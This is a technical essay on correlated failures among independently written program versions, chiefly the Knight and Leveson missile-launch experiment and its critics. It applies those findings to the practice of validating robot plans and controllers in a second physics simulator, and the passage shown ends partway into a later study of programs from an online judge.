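# Correlated failures among independently developed programs, and what they imply for checking plans in a second simulator

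## Program versions, simulators and the idea of an independent check

Engineers who cannot easily verify a program's output often compare it with the output of a second program, written separately to do the same job. They assume that two teams working apart should make different mistakes, so an answer that both programs give is probably right. This assumption fails when the programs go wrong on the same inputs more often than they would by chance, which is called correlated failure. Researchers have studied correlated failure since the 1980s, mainly for flight control, reactor shutdown and other systems where a wrong output can kill people. The same concern applies whenever people test a plan in two simulators before carrying it out.

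*Simultaneous Contact Sequence and Patch Planning for Dynamic Locomotion* (Dhédin, Zhao and Khadiv, 2025) describes a planner for a four-legged robot that has to cross a gap or climb onto a box. The planner searches over which foot touches which surface at each moment, and an optimiser then fits a whole-body motion to that sequence. Each candidate scores higher the fewer collisions it has and the more closely its motion satisfies the model's equations. The model makes simplifying assumptions, such as that a foot in contact never slips. Dhédin and colleagues ran plans in MuJoCo, a general-purpose physics simulator that other people had written, before running them on the real robot.

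Suppose that a plan for climbing the box scores well in the planner's fast, simplified model (the *fast model*), and that the robot also reaches the top in MuJoCo, a separately built and more detailed simulator (the *checking simulator*). A *false pass* occurs when either one accepts a plan that is unacceptable in reality. The search returns only plans that pass the fast model, so the second pass is useful only to the extent that the checking simulator rejects bad plans that the fast model accepted. A simulator that is right about 99 ordinary plans in 100 could still be wrong about most of those bad plans.

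Developers of humanoid robots follow a similar routine with trained controllers. In *Humanoid-Gym*, Gu, Wang and Chen (2024) trained walking controllers in Isaac Gym, which runs thousands of simulated robots at once with some loss of accuracy, and then tested them in the slower, more accurate MuJoCo. In *Booster Lab*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained theirs in Isaac Gym's successor and replayed them in MuJoCo, which they call "an independent dynamics engine", then in a third simulator, Webots, and finally on hardware. "Independent" here means that different people wrote the engine. That its errors are also statistically independent is a separate claim, which software engineers were debating decades before anyone applied it to robots.

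### The multiplication argument

In the software literature, a *version* is one of several programs written separately to do the same job. A *fault* is a mistake in a program, and a *failure* is a wrong output on a particular input. A fault can remain in a program for years before an input causes it to produce a failure.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed *N-version programming* in the late 1970s, which runs N versions of a program on the same input and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* notes that the idea comes from hardware. In triple modular redundancy, three copies of a component feed a voter, and two working copies outvote a broken one. If each copy fails with probability p, independently of the others, at least two fail with probability 3p² − 2p³. For p = 1/1,000, that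 is about three in a million. Redundancy helps only if p is below one half.

Copies work in hardware because much of what goes wrong there is physical, and one chip can burn out while its twin keeps running. Copying a program does nothing about its faults, since every copy has all of them. That is why N-version programming needs separate teams. (Hardware designers do not escape the problem entirely. Knight and Leveson cite an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.)

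For two versions, Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, writes the ideal as a product:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

If the versions fail independently, two that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would fail together once in a million. With N equally reliable versions, the probability that all of them fail is the single failure probability raised to the power N, so each extra version appears to make a joint failure 1,000 times less likely.

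The rule that holds for any pair of programs is slightly different:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails)

Two programs, A and B, have *independent failures* if learning that A has failed on an input does not change the probability that B fails on it. Suppose each program fails on one input in 1,000. If B fails on one in ten of the inputs on which A fails, the two fail together on one input in 10,000, a hundred times the rate of one in a million expected if their failures were independent. B's overall failure rate is the same in both cases.

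A program that fails on some input will normally fail on it every time, so Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, treat the selection of inputs as random. Each program has a failure set, the inputs it handles wrongly. In use, it receives inputs according to a probability distribution, which they call the demand profile. Its probability of failure is the total probability of the inputs in its failure set under this profile. Two versions fail together on the inputs that their failure sets share.

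Suppose two program versions each fail on 1,000 of a million equally likely inputs. If their failures were statistically independent, the expected number of inputs on which both fail would be one. The actual number could be anywhere from zero to 1,000, even if the programmers worked separately. Knight and Leveson tested this and found that coincident failures were substantially more frequent than they would be under independence.

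### Agreement as a sign of correctness

N-version programming uses the extra versions while the system is running, whereas *back-to-back testing* uses them earlier to find faults. Testers run two versions on the same inputs and investigate only where the outputs disagree. Vouk and McAllister (1990), in *Software Reliability Through Fault-Avoidance and Fault-Tolerance*, recommend searching every version for the fault, even when only one disagrees with the rest, because the search can uncover mistakes that the outputs had not exposed.

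Comparing the outputs of two versions can make testing cheaper. Working out the right answer by hand is slow, and for much real-time software it is the main expense of testing. If testers can treat agreement as correctness, they can run very large numbers of cases and examine only the few where the versions disagree. Knight and Leveson describe this as a common argument for writing two versions. They also point out that it is circular. In two earlier experiments, the researchers counted outputs as correct wherever two versions agreed and made no separate check, so they would not necessarily have found an error common to both.

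### From program versions to simulators

The vocabulary carries over to simulated plans fairly directly.

| Software | Simulation |
|---|---|
| Version | Simulator |
| Input | Plan, together with its starting conditions |
| Output | Simulated motion, and a verdict of pass or fail |
| Fault | Mistake in the simulator's code, numerical method, physics or data |
| Failure | Wrong verdict on a plan |
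| Coincident failure | Wrong verdicts from both simulators on one plan; the dangerous kind is two false passes |

A *shared error*, in what follows, is an error present in both simulators that makes both give a false pass to the same plan.

A plan checked in two simulators goes ahead only if both pass it, rather than by majority vote. The closest equivalent in software is what Bishop calls a fail-safe pair. Knight and Leveson give two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold. In the Gothenburg area, Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs and switched the lights to red if the results differed. Disagreement in such a pair causes a delay or, for a planner, perhaps the loss of a good plan. Harm comes when both members are wrong together, so how often that happens matters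 more here than either member's separate failure rate.

Simulators correspond to program versions less closely than the table suggests. A program either meets its specification on an input or does not, whereas every simulator departs from reality on purpose. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that when two simulated bodies overlap slightly, the PhysX engine pushes them apart within a single time step, up to a speed limit that the user can set, while MuJoCo treats contact as soft and separates them over several steps. Because both methods are deliberate approximations, two simulators can produce different motions without a fault in either, and somebody has to decide how large a difference matters. It is more useful to ask whether a simulator's verdict on a plan matches what the real robot would do.

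That question is hard to answer because simulation seldom has a trusted reference. Knight and Leveson could score their programs on a million random inputs against an extra program that they had good reason to trust. For a robot plan, the reference is the real robot, and nobody runs a million trials on one. *SimEX* (2026), a study of coding agents that repair robot programs, uses a second simulator in place of the real robot. For two of its tasks, the agent works in MuJoCo and is evaluated in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. The two simulators differ in physics implementation, contact solver, assets and system parameters, and the agent cannot inspect the state or source code of the evaluation simulator. The separation is careful, but an error common to both simulators would still go unnoticed, because the second simulator is also the reference. The roles were reversed in *Humanoid-Gym*, where MuJoCo was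 used to check an NVIDIA simulator. "Higher fidelity" therefore seems to depend on the task and on which simulators are being compared.

The analogy between program versions and simulators is weakest in how inputs are chosen. A failure probability depends on the demand profile, which is the distribution of inputs. The software experiments drew their inputs at random, whereas a planner searches many candidates and returns one with a high score. If the planner's model overrates some plans, perhaps because the robot's feet never slip in it, the search will tend to find those plans. Failure rates measured on ordinary motions are then a poor guide to whether the returned plan will fail.

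### Three layers of shared error

Oberkampf and Trucano, in *Verification and validation benchmarks*, separate three possible sources of error in a simulation: the software coding, the numerical accuracy of the solution, and the accuracy of the physics model. Two simulators that look unrelated in one of these respects may be nearly identical in another, and they can share an error in any of the three.

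At the layer of *code*, different simulators often contain the same physics engine. The robot-manipulation benchmarks RoboTwin and RoboDojo run on SAPIEN and Isaac Sim respectively, and both simulators use PhysX. In one RoboTwin episode, a robot set a can down in a basket, and the can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres per second while no part of the robot was touching it. Zhou and colleagues traced such ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection, which made the engine compute an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the basket's thin wall when the two were not touching. On RoboDojo, 7 of 40 episodes with one controller also contained ejections. Zhou and colleagues did not repeat the causal test there, so the same threshold is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

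MuJoCo produced only 7 such events in 700 episodes across two other benchmarks, and all of them were slower. The tasks differed, so the rates are hard to compare, but Zhou and colleagues also ran a matched test, placing the same can at 300 positions in the same basket. PhysX with RoboTwin's settings threw the can out in 91% of cases, and MuJoCo with its default settings did so in 5%.

Most of these errors make a good action look bad, but some make a bad action look good, because an ejected can may land back in the basket. On five container tasks, one controller had 19 successes that included an ejection. When Zhou and colleagues replayed the same actions with the ejection slowed down, 10 of the 19 failed. Someone who searched for a plan in SAPIEN and checked it in Isaac Sim would be using the same contact engine both times.

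A rewritten program can still use the original's *numerical method*. *ComFree-Sim* (2026) describes MJWarp as in effect a reimplementation of MuJoCo for graphics processors. Rewriting a program may well remove a coding error, but the method's approximations, such as soft contact, remain. *ComFree-Sim* uses the pair as a strong baseline for motion planning because there is so little mismatch between the simulator that optimises a motion and the one that plays it out. That similarity would make one program a weak check on the other, since a motion that depends on some quirk of MuJoCo's contacts in one will probably work in the other too.

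The last layer is *physics or data*. Two simulators that share no code or method can still go wrong together here, because calibrating them on the same measurements makes each more accurate but also makes their remaining errors more alike. Chen and colleagues measured how the torque of their robot's motors falls off with speed, took limits from the curves (60 newton-metres at the knee, for example), and put them into one adapted model that they used for both training and validation. This was sensible, since the limits came from the actual hardware and made both stages more accurate. But if someone had misread the knee curve, the controller would have learned to rely on torque that the real knee lacks, and a second engine with the same limit would have allowed that torque too, leaving the error undetected.

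Program versions have a similar weak point in their common specification. Bishop reports an experiment with three versions of a reactor-trip program in which specification mistakes accounted for 12 of the 104 initial faults and 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing removed most of the coding faults but few of the specification faults. Simulators may well follow the same pattern, with coding errors removed first and errors in the common equations and measurements last.

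### Matching and differing wrong answers

A *coincident failure* occurs when two versions fail on the same input, whether or not their wrong outputs match. Comparing the outputs detects the failure only if they differ. If the right answer is 12, a comparison flags outputs of 10 and 15 but misses the error when both versions output 10.

Vouk and McAllister give a formula that can be used to calculate how many random tests are needed to see two versions disagree. Suppose that a similar fault in both versions makes both fail on one input in 200. If their wrong answers never match, about 920 tests give a 99% chance of seeing a disagreement. If the wrong answers match nine times in ten, the same chance takes about 9,200 tests, and if they always match, no number of tests is enough.

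If two simulators return only pass or fail, they always agree when both are wrong about a plan, even if their errors are unrelated, because there is only one possible wrong answer. Comparing the simulated motions reveals some of the differences that these verdicts hide. For example, the robot may reach the top of the box in both simulators while a front foot holds in one and slides two centimetres in the other, which is a reason to examine the plan more closely before risking the hardware. Simulators always differ a little, so many of the differences flagged this way will be harmless. Comparing motions also won't catch a wrong knee limit that both simulators took from the same measurement if it produces the same wrong motion in both.

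## The Knight and Leveson experiment

Measuring how often separate teams make the same mistake requires many programs for the same job, a very large number of inputs, and the right answer for each input. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, assembled all three in the mid-1980s. Other researchers had already found common faults in separately written programs, but Knight and Leveson note that nobody had designed an experiment that could show whether the failures were statistically independent.

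### Twenty-seven programs for one decision

Students in graduate and final-year computer science classes wrote 27 versions of a Pascal program, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. The problem came from an aerospace company. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes, as points on a plane, and decides whether to launch a missile at whatever caused them. It first evaluates 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Rules supplied with the input combine these conditions in pairs to fill a 15-by-15 table of true and false values. The program then reduces the table to a list of 15 values and launches only if all 15 are true.

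The table, the list and the final decision make 225 + 15 + 1 = 241 outputs. Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any of the 241 was wrong or if the program crashed. This standard is strict because a program could get an entry in the table wrong and still output the right launch decision.

The students knew the purpose of the experiment and had instructions not to discuss the work with each other, though they could consult any books they liked. They sent questions about the specification by email, and if a question exposed a general flaw, the answer went to everyone. Researchers at the Research Triangle Institute had used an earlier form of the specification, and Knight and Leveson rewrote it to remove the ambiguities that had come up there. They also gave every student the same function for comparing real numbers to a limited precision, because in the earlier work harmless rounding differences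 had looked like failures.

Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. Knight and Leveson drew a different 200 for each program, because a single set would have removed the same faults from all of them. The test was not very demanding, since a program that fails on one input in 100 has about a 13% chance of passing it.

The right answers came from a 28th program, the "gold" program, written in Fortran for the earlier experiment and already run on several million cases. Knight and Leveson translated it into Pascal and had people review it step by step. They concede that all 28 programs could have had a fault in common. The comparison would have missed such a fault, so the true number of coincident failures would have been higher than their count.

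Between May and September 1984, fifteen computers ran all the programs on the same million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual radar event. If such an event happened every ten minutes, a million of them would take about twenty years.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst, version 22, failed 9,656 times. All the versions together failed 18,962 times, an average of 702 each. Most of the programs were more reliable than their programmers had estimated.

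### The test of independence

If the versions had failed independently, some inputs would still have defeated two of them by chance. Knight and Leveson calculated how many. Let p₁ be version 1's failure rate over the million inputs, p₂ version 2's, and so on up to p₂₇. Under independence, the probability that no version fails on a random input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the probability that exactly one fails is

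P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail is P₂₊ = 1 − P₀ − P₁. The expected counts, calculated from the observed failure rates, and the actual counts are as follows.

| Versions failing on an input | Inputs expected under independence | Inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 981,165 | 983,539 |
| One | 18,708 | 15,206 |
| Two or more | 127 | 1,255 |

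Both columns contain the same total number of failures, but the observed failures were concentrated on fewer inputs. Of the 1,255 inputs on which more than one version failed, 551 caused failures in two versions, 343 in three, 242 in four, and 119 in five or more, including two inputs that each caused failures in eight.

To decide whether chance could produce such a gap, Knight and Leveson calculated

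z = (K − nP₂₊) / √(nP₂₊(1 − P₂₊))

where n is the million inputs and K is 1,255. The denominator is the standard deviation that K would have under independence, about 11 inputs. The result was z = 100.51, so the observed count lay about a hundred standard deviations above the expected one. A value over 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

The z value of 100.51 implies an expected count of about 126. The printed failure counts give 127, as does the recalculation in Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Its author warns that the normal approximation behind z can mislead when probabilities are close to zero, but says the gap between the observed and expected counts is far too large for that to matter.

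The z value of 100 mostly reflects how much data there was. With a tenth as many inputs and the same failure rates, it would have been about 32. The ratio of 1,255 to 126, which is about ten, shows the size of the effect more clearly.

### How much of one program's failures another catches

If we pick one of the 18,962 failures and one of the other 26 versions at random, how likely is that version to have failed on the same input?

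The counts of coincident failures give the probability that when one version fails on an input, another version picked at random fails on it too. Each of the 18,962 failures can be paired with any of the 26 other versions, which makes 493,012 possible pairings. An input on which two versions fail gives two pairings in which both fail, one on which three fail gives six, and one on which eight fail gives 56. Over all 1,255 inputs with coincident failures, the total is 9,100, so the probability is 9,100/493,012, or about 1.8%. Under independence it would have been about 0.05%, so coincident failures of two versions were about 36 times as common as chance predicts.

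The same figure means that the average second version gave the right answer on about 98% of the inputs on which the first one failed, so comparing the two outputs would have exposed those failures. A second version was therefore an effective check, even though the multiplication rule badly underestimated how often versions would fail together.

Version 22, from Irvine, produced half of all the failures, and few of them were shared, which lowers the average rate of shared failure. The average Virginia version failed on 0.12% of the inputs on which version 22 failed, compared with 3.4% of those on which the other Irvine versions failed. For someone checking a fairly good program, the rate is likely to be closer to 3.4%.

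The number of shared failures also varied between pairs, which averages don't show. Knight and Leveson published this number for every pair of one Virginia version and one Irvine version. Some of these pairs appear below, with the number of shared failures expected if the two versions failed independently.

| Virginia version (failures) | Irvine version (failures) | Shared failures | Expected under independence |
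|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (71) | 12 (427) | 71 | 0.03 |
| 7 (71) | 14 (1,368) | 71 | 0.1 |
| 8 (323) | 20 (936) | 323 | 0.3 |
| 3 (2,297) | 25 (97) | 94 | 0.2 |
| 3 (2,297) | 22 (9,656) | 52 | 22 |
| 6 (1,149) | 22 (9,656) | 15 | 11 |
| 3 (2,297) | 24 (260) | 0 | 0.6 |

Versions 12 and 14 each failed on all 71 inputs where version 7 failed. Although version 12 was right on 99.96% of all inputs, it would have caught none of version 7's failures. Version 7 would have been a much better check on version 12, because it was right on 356 of the 427 inputs where version 12 failed. So it matters which program does the work and which checks it, and the same is true of a fast model and the simulator that checks it.

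Version 24 failed 260 times but shared no failures with any Virginia version. About one shared failure would be expected if the versions failed independently. Versions 6 and 22 also came close to the number expected under independence. Of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both versions failed at least once, 54 shared no failures. Two pairs, versions 3 and 20 and versions 8 and 20, accounted for more than a third of all shared failures in the table.

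A team with only two programs usually cannot tell from their separate failure rates whether they resemble programs 7 and 12 or programs 6 and 22.

Having programmers at different universities did little to prevent shared failures. Pairs of programs from different universities shared 1,773 failures, about thirty times the 59 expected if failures were independent. Pairs from the same university shared the remaining 2,777, about forty times the expected 69. Working on the same campus may have made the programs a little more alike, but a few pairs that happened to share many failures could also produce a difference of that size.

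### Majority voting in the same data

The experiment became well known as evidence against N-version programming, although the same data show a considerable gain in reliability from it. The versions can be combined into 2,925 different groups of three. If each group votes, it fails on an input when at least two of its members fail. An input on which two versions fail therefore causes 25 groups to fail, and one on which eight versions fail causes 588 groups to fail. Adding these up over the 1,255 inputs gives an average of 36.7 failures per million for a group of three, compared with 702 per million for a single version.

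Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, also arrive at 36.7 failures in a million, and put the improvement at 19 times. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 1.1 in a million, an improvement of more than 600 times. Voting was much more reliable than the average single program, but far less reliable than the multiplication argument predicts. Nearly two thirds of the groups' failures came from the 361 inputs on which four or more versions failed.

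Part of the gain came from outvoting version 22. When Littlewood and colleagues removed it, the average failure rate of a single version halved, but the rate for groups of three fell only from about 37 to 32 in a million, so the improvement dropped from 19-fold to 11-fold. Removing the four worst versions reduced the improvement to 7-fold, but removing the nine worst raised it to 47-fold. This suggests that the benefit depends heavily on which few programs are in the set, and a team that can afford only three versions can't average out this variation.

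Some groups of three were no more reliable than a single version. Versions 7, 12 and 14 would have failed together on 71 inputs, so version 7 alone would have done at least as well as the three voting. Littlewood and colleagues also point out in their 2001 review that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

A fail-safe pair of versions goes ahead only when both agree. In the same data, both members of the average pair failed on 13 inputs in a million, while the average single version failed on 54 times as many. But the pair would have stopped on roughly 1,400 inputs in a million because only one version was right.

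### Cosines, straight lines and special inputs

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults. Some were ordinary slips. One programmer wrote *i* for *j* in an array index, which caused 1,297 failures. Another forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. The faults shared by several programs were subtler.

Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. This is a reasonable shortcut in exact arithmetic, because different angles between 0° and 180° have different cosines. But cosines barely change near 0°. Those of 0.1° and 0.2° both round to 1.0000, so a program working to limited precision can treat the two angles as equal. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program. Only eight times did it cause more than one of them to fail on the same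 input, so programs can have the same fault without often failing together.

Other programmers made mistakes in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. One method is to measure the angle at one point between the lines to the other two. The angle is 0° if that point is at one end and 180° if it is in the middle, and more than one programmer forgot the 180° case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the surrounding code was different. The first program also failed on all 37 inputs that triggered the mistake in the second.

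*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990), a later study by the same group, found that programs also failed together when their programmers had made different logical errors. Some inputs were special cases that were hard to handle in several parts of the solution. As an invented example, three echoes almost in a straight line are awkward both for a routine that measures the angle between them and for one that draws a circle through them. Two programs could then fail on the same input, one because of a mistake in its angle routine and the other because of a mistake in its circle routine. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to prevent such failures.

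This makes it hard to judge independence by reading the code. Two simulators could have entirely different contact routines, with a different mistake in each, and still both go wrong when a foot lands on the edge of a box, because edges are hard for any contact routine to handle. The usual explanation for such failures is that some inputs are harder than others.

The size of the region of failing inputs varies greatly from fault to fault. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes maps that Knight and Paul Ammann made by varying two coordinates of the radar points and keeping everything else fixed. For one fault they could see the region on a grid with a spacing of 0.2, and for another they needed a spacing of a millionth. In both cases, every point they tried inside the region's boundary made the program fail. They also took inputs that had caused a failure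 and moved the points very slightly. According to Littlewood and colleagues' review, the chance that a program failed again ranged from zero for some faults to 99% for others.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, which surprised Knight and Leveson. They suggest that programmers may make many similar mistakes. They also suggest that common faults may survive testing better than unique ones. A compiler or a few test runs will catch many random slips, but a misunderstanding of geometry is harder to catch because the person who has it will probably not think of the test that would reveal it. If this is right, testing two programs makes each more reliable, but the remaining faults are more likely to be shared. The experiment cannot confirm this because the students kept no record of the faults they removed before submitting their programs.

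Knight and Leveson also concluded that the specification was not to blame, because none of the common faults seemed to come from an ambiguity or omission in it. They may have underestimated the specification's role. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents and traced many coincident failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

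### The dispute

Avizienis and three of his former students at UCLA, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticised the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections one by one and answered them, somewhat heatedly, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (about 1990).

The critics said that their own experiments had produced different results. In a UCLA project, teams had written a flight control program in six languages and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that the relevant measure was whether programs fail on the same inputs, because a voter compares outputs, and that the UCLA researchers had published no test of this. Many of the coincident failures in the 27 programs came from faults that looked unrelated. Fault counts are also a poor guide to reliability.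 Version 26 had seven faults and failed 883 times, whereas version 22 had three and failed 9,656 times.

Another complaint was that the programmers were students, and 21 of the 27 had spent less than a year programming outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA programmers were students too, and that being paid to work over the summer was unlikely to have changed the kind of mistakes they made. They also described an Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience whose program failed on some of the same inputs as that of a Virginia student with none, though this is only one case. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates, and takes this as a sign that using students had raised the rate in Knight and Leveson's experiment. But a lower failure rate does not by itself make the remaining failures more independent.

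Avizienis and Lyu also objected that the problem was too small. Its specification was six pages long, and the shortest program had 327 lines, while the UCLA flight control problem had a 64-page specification and took at least 1,250 lines. Knight and Leveson answered that both problems were tiny by industrial standards, where a medium-sized program has 50,000 lines or more. They added that the UCLA specification was long because it told the programmers which algorithms to use, which left them less room to differ. Their reply is a fair criticism of the comparison, but it does not show that their result holds for large programs. Their original paper had already limited the result to the duplication of small pieces of a larger system.

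The argument about method was the hardest to settle. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous N-version process, with set rules for development and communication, would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph called 200 acceptance cases far too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs first and that the 200 cases only checked that each program was fit for the experiment. Testing Avizienis's conjecture required having teams write the same program under different methods and comparing the numbers of coincident failures, which nobody had done.

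Kelly attributed the related faults to a lack of systematic testing. Knight and Leveson disputed this, citing a study of eight programs by Timothy Shimeall and Leveson in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures. They also cited the UCLA figures, which included one identical pair among the 82 faults found before acceptance and another among 11 found later. The proportion rose, as it should if shared faults are more likely to survive testing, though two pairs are very little evidence.

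Joseph also argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match, so the experiment had overstated the danger by counting every case in which a majority of the programs failed. Knight and Leveson replied that a system also fails if it produces no output when it should. After the criticism, a new vote on the programs' outputs, taken one element at a time, gave the same results. Joseph's objection is stronger for a pair of simulators, because stopping is the intended response when they disagree.

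Knight and Leveson's conclusions hold up well in most of these exchanges, partly because they had claimed so little. They had rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently for one problem, and advised caution about relying on independence in systems that could kill people, but they had not said that N-version programming never works.

Bishop made a more technical criticism of the problem Knight and Leveson chose. The launch conditions contain many OR operations, so a condition may be true if any one of many sets of echoes satisfies it. A program that misjudges one set still gets the condition right whenever another set satisfies it. The mistake affects the result only on inputs where no other set satisfies the condition, and those inputs expose the mistakes of every version at once.

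Suppose that program A makes an internal error with probability a and program B with probability b, independently, and that the OR lets errors through on a fraction s of inputs. A then fails with probability sa, B with probability sb, and both together with probability sab. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives s²ab, so the true rate is higher by a factor of 1/s. If errors get through on one input in 30, the programs fail together 30 times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers' mistakes are unrelated.

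Bishop estimates that masking could raise coincident failures in the launch problem by a factor of ten to a hundred, and says this may be a worst case. The average excess of 36 times falls within that range, so masking could in principle account for much of it, but it cannot easily account for the worst pairs. Versions 7 and 12 failed together more than 2,000 times as often as independence predicts. For masking alone to cause this, version 12 would have to make an internal error almost every time the OR let one through.

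Something similar probably happens when simulators classify plans as pass or fail. If a robot clears the edge of a box by ten centimetres, a small error in either simulator won't change the result, but if the margin is two millimetres, almost any error can. Both simulators are then at risk of giving the wrong result on the same plan, even if their errors are unrelated.

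## Later experiments with human programmers and with AI coding agents

Knight and Leveson's 1986 result came from students who each wrote the same small program in the same language. Later groups changed the problem, the programmers and the amount of testing. In one of these later experiments, versions failed together about as often as they would if their failures were independent. In another, joint failures exceeded that rate by much more than they had in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

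### Reactor protection

In the Project on Diverse Software (PODS), teams in England, Norway and Finland each wrote a program for a simple nuclear reactor protection system. The programmers were experienced and worked under good quality control. According to Bishop, who took part, testing the three programs back to back exposed seven faults, all from omissions and ambiguities in the specification and none from design mistakes. Five faults affected only one program, because the teams had interpreted the text differently, and the other two each affected two programs.

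Knight and Leveson had concluded that their own specification was not to blame. The results may differ because the two groups had removed different mistakes beforehand. Knight and Leveson's launch specification had already been used in an earlier experiment, whereas the PODS teams had cleaned up their code, leaving the mistakes in their specification. The seven faults in the three PODS programs are too few to show what proportion of faults usually comes from the specification.

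A follow-up project took early PODS programs, which still contained both kinds of fault, and modified them so that each fault could be switched on by itself. For every pair of faults, the researchers calculated a dependency factor:

D = P(A and B both fail) / (P(A fails) × P(B fails))

D is 1 if the failures are independent. For many pairs it was far above 1, mostly because of the known specification faults. For others it was far below 1, which means the programs failed together less often than they would by chance. In those pairs, one fault could only turn a correct 0 into a 1 and the other could only turn a correct 1 into a 0, so at most one program could get any given answer wrong. The same could happen with simulators. If one simulator's friction error only makes feet slip too easily, the simulator will reject some good plans, but the error is unlikely to make it accept a bad plan that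 depends on grip.

Bishop also reports a re-run of PODS in which back-to-back testing found 31 of 33 distinct faults. When the researchers compared the new programs with the original, supposedly perfect ones, they found that the originals shared a fault and that the acceptance test had been wrong.

### A navigation problem, programmed twice

NASA sponsored a larger experiment in 1985. The program had to estimate the acceleration of an aircraft or spacecraft from eight sensors mounted on the four faces of a pyramid, and to detect and ignore any failed sensors. Sixty programmers at four universities developed and certified 20 versions (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*). Teams of two wrote the code. They asked more than 200 questions about the specification, according to *Development of N-version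 software samples for an experiment in software fault tolerance*. After more than 1,200 acceptance and certification tests, the versions ran on 920,746 further inputs.

*Software Reliability Experiments Data Analysis and Investigation* (Walker and Caglayan, 1991) gives failure counts for the program versions that failed at least once. Seven other versions never failed. Two or more versions failed on the same input 21,545 times, about eight times the roughly 2,700 expected if the versions had failed independently at their individual rates.

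Two versions caused nearly all of this excess by failing together on at least 20,000 inputs. The main fault in the version from the University of California, Los Angeles, was a wrongly initialised variable. The version from the University of Illinois did not set the best estimate of acceleration after a system failure. The Los Angeles version also had this second fault, but the fault never made both versions fail on the same input. The shared failures therefore seem to have come from different mistakes in the two versions.

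Walker and Caglayan found this pattern elsewhere in the data. They attributed the correlated failures of 14 pairs of versions to similar misconceptions, and listed 17 more pairs whose programmers had made unrelated errors. Four of the errors tended to appear together when the sensors were badly misaligned or the tolerance for disagreement between them was small. Among the 20 actual programs, groups that combined programs from different universities were about as reliable as groups chosen without regard to university.

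Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote a program for the NASA problem in 2002, using C and a corrected specification. Five kinds of shared fault from the American experiment appeared again during acceptance testing, even though the teams worked 17 years later, in a different programming language and education system. For example, 11 of the NASA teams and four of the Hong Kong teams forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits.

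The finished programs were much better, however. Thirty of the 34 made no mistakes on 100,000 random inputs, and the other four failed 4,731 times in all. On 57 inputs, two of them failed together. Multiplying the failure rates of every pair predicts about 63 such inputs if failures are independent, so overall the programs did not fail together more often than chance would predict.

Individual pairs did depart from independence. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when eight joint failures would be expected by chance, whereas versions 22 and 29 never failed together, when 17 would be expected. The state of the sensors seems to explain this. Versions 22 and 34 both failed mostly when one more sensor broke during the run, while version 29 failed only in exceptional combinations of sensor failures. If the expected number for versions 22 and 34 is calculated separately for each operating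 condition and then added up, it rises from eight to between 23 and 24, close to the 25 that Cai and colleagues observed. The two programs tended to fail in the same conditions, but within each condition their failures were close to independent.

Bishop's review describes an experiment relevant to Avizienis's conjecture that a stricter process would prevent most shared faults. The University of Iowa and Rockwell developed 12 flight-control programs under set rules for communication and with much heavier acceptance testing than usual. After the first acceptance test, seven programs had no known faults, and the average group of three was about 13 times as reliable as a single version. After the second, 11 had no known faults, so no group of three could have a faulty majority. This is encouraging for N-version programming, but it provides little evidence about whether failures are independent,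 because measuring that requires at least two faulty programs. There was also no comparison group, so the testing may have contributed more to reliability than the rules did.

### Larger systems and larger samples

Most of these programs were small. Anderson and colleagues (1985) used a more realistic system, for naval command and control, in which a second version took over when a check rejected the first one's output. This backup masked about 70% of failures. In Knight and Leveson's data, the average second version would have exposed about 98% of failures, but the two figures measure different things. A backup masks a failure only if the check detects it, the program recovers in time and the second version then produces the right answer.

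Van der Meulen (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, used programs from the Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and marks answers submitted from all over the world. The site had collected more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen ran programs for a selection of these problems on test sets of, in most cases, 2,500 or 10,000 inputs, and compared the results with those of a program chosen as correct.

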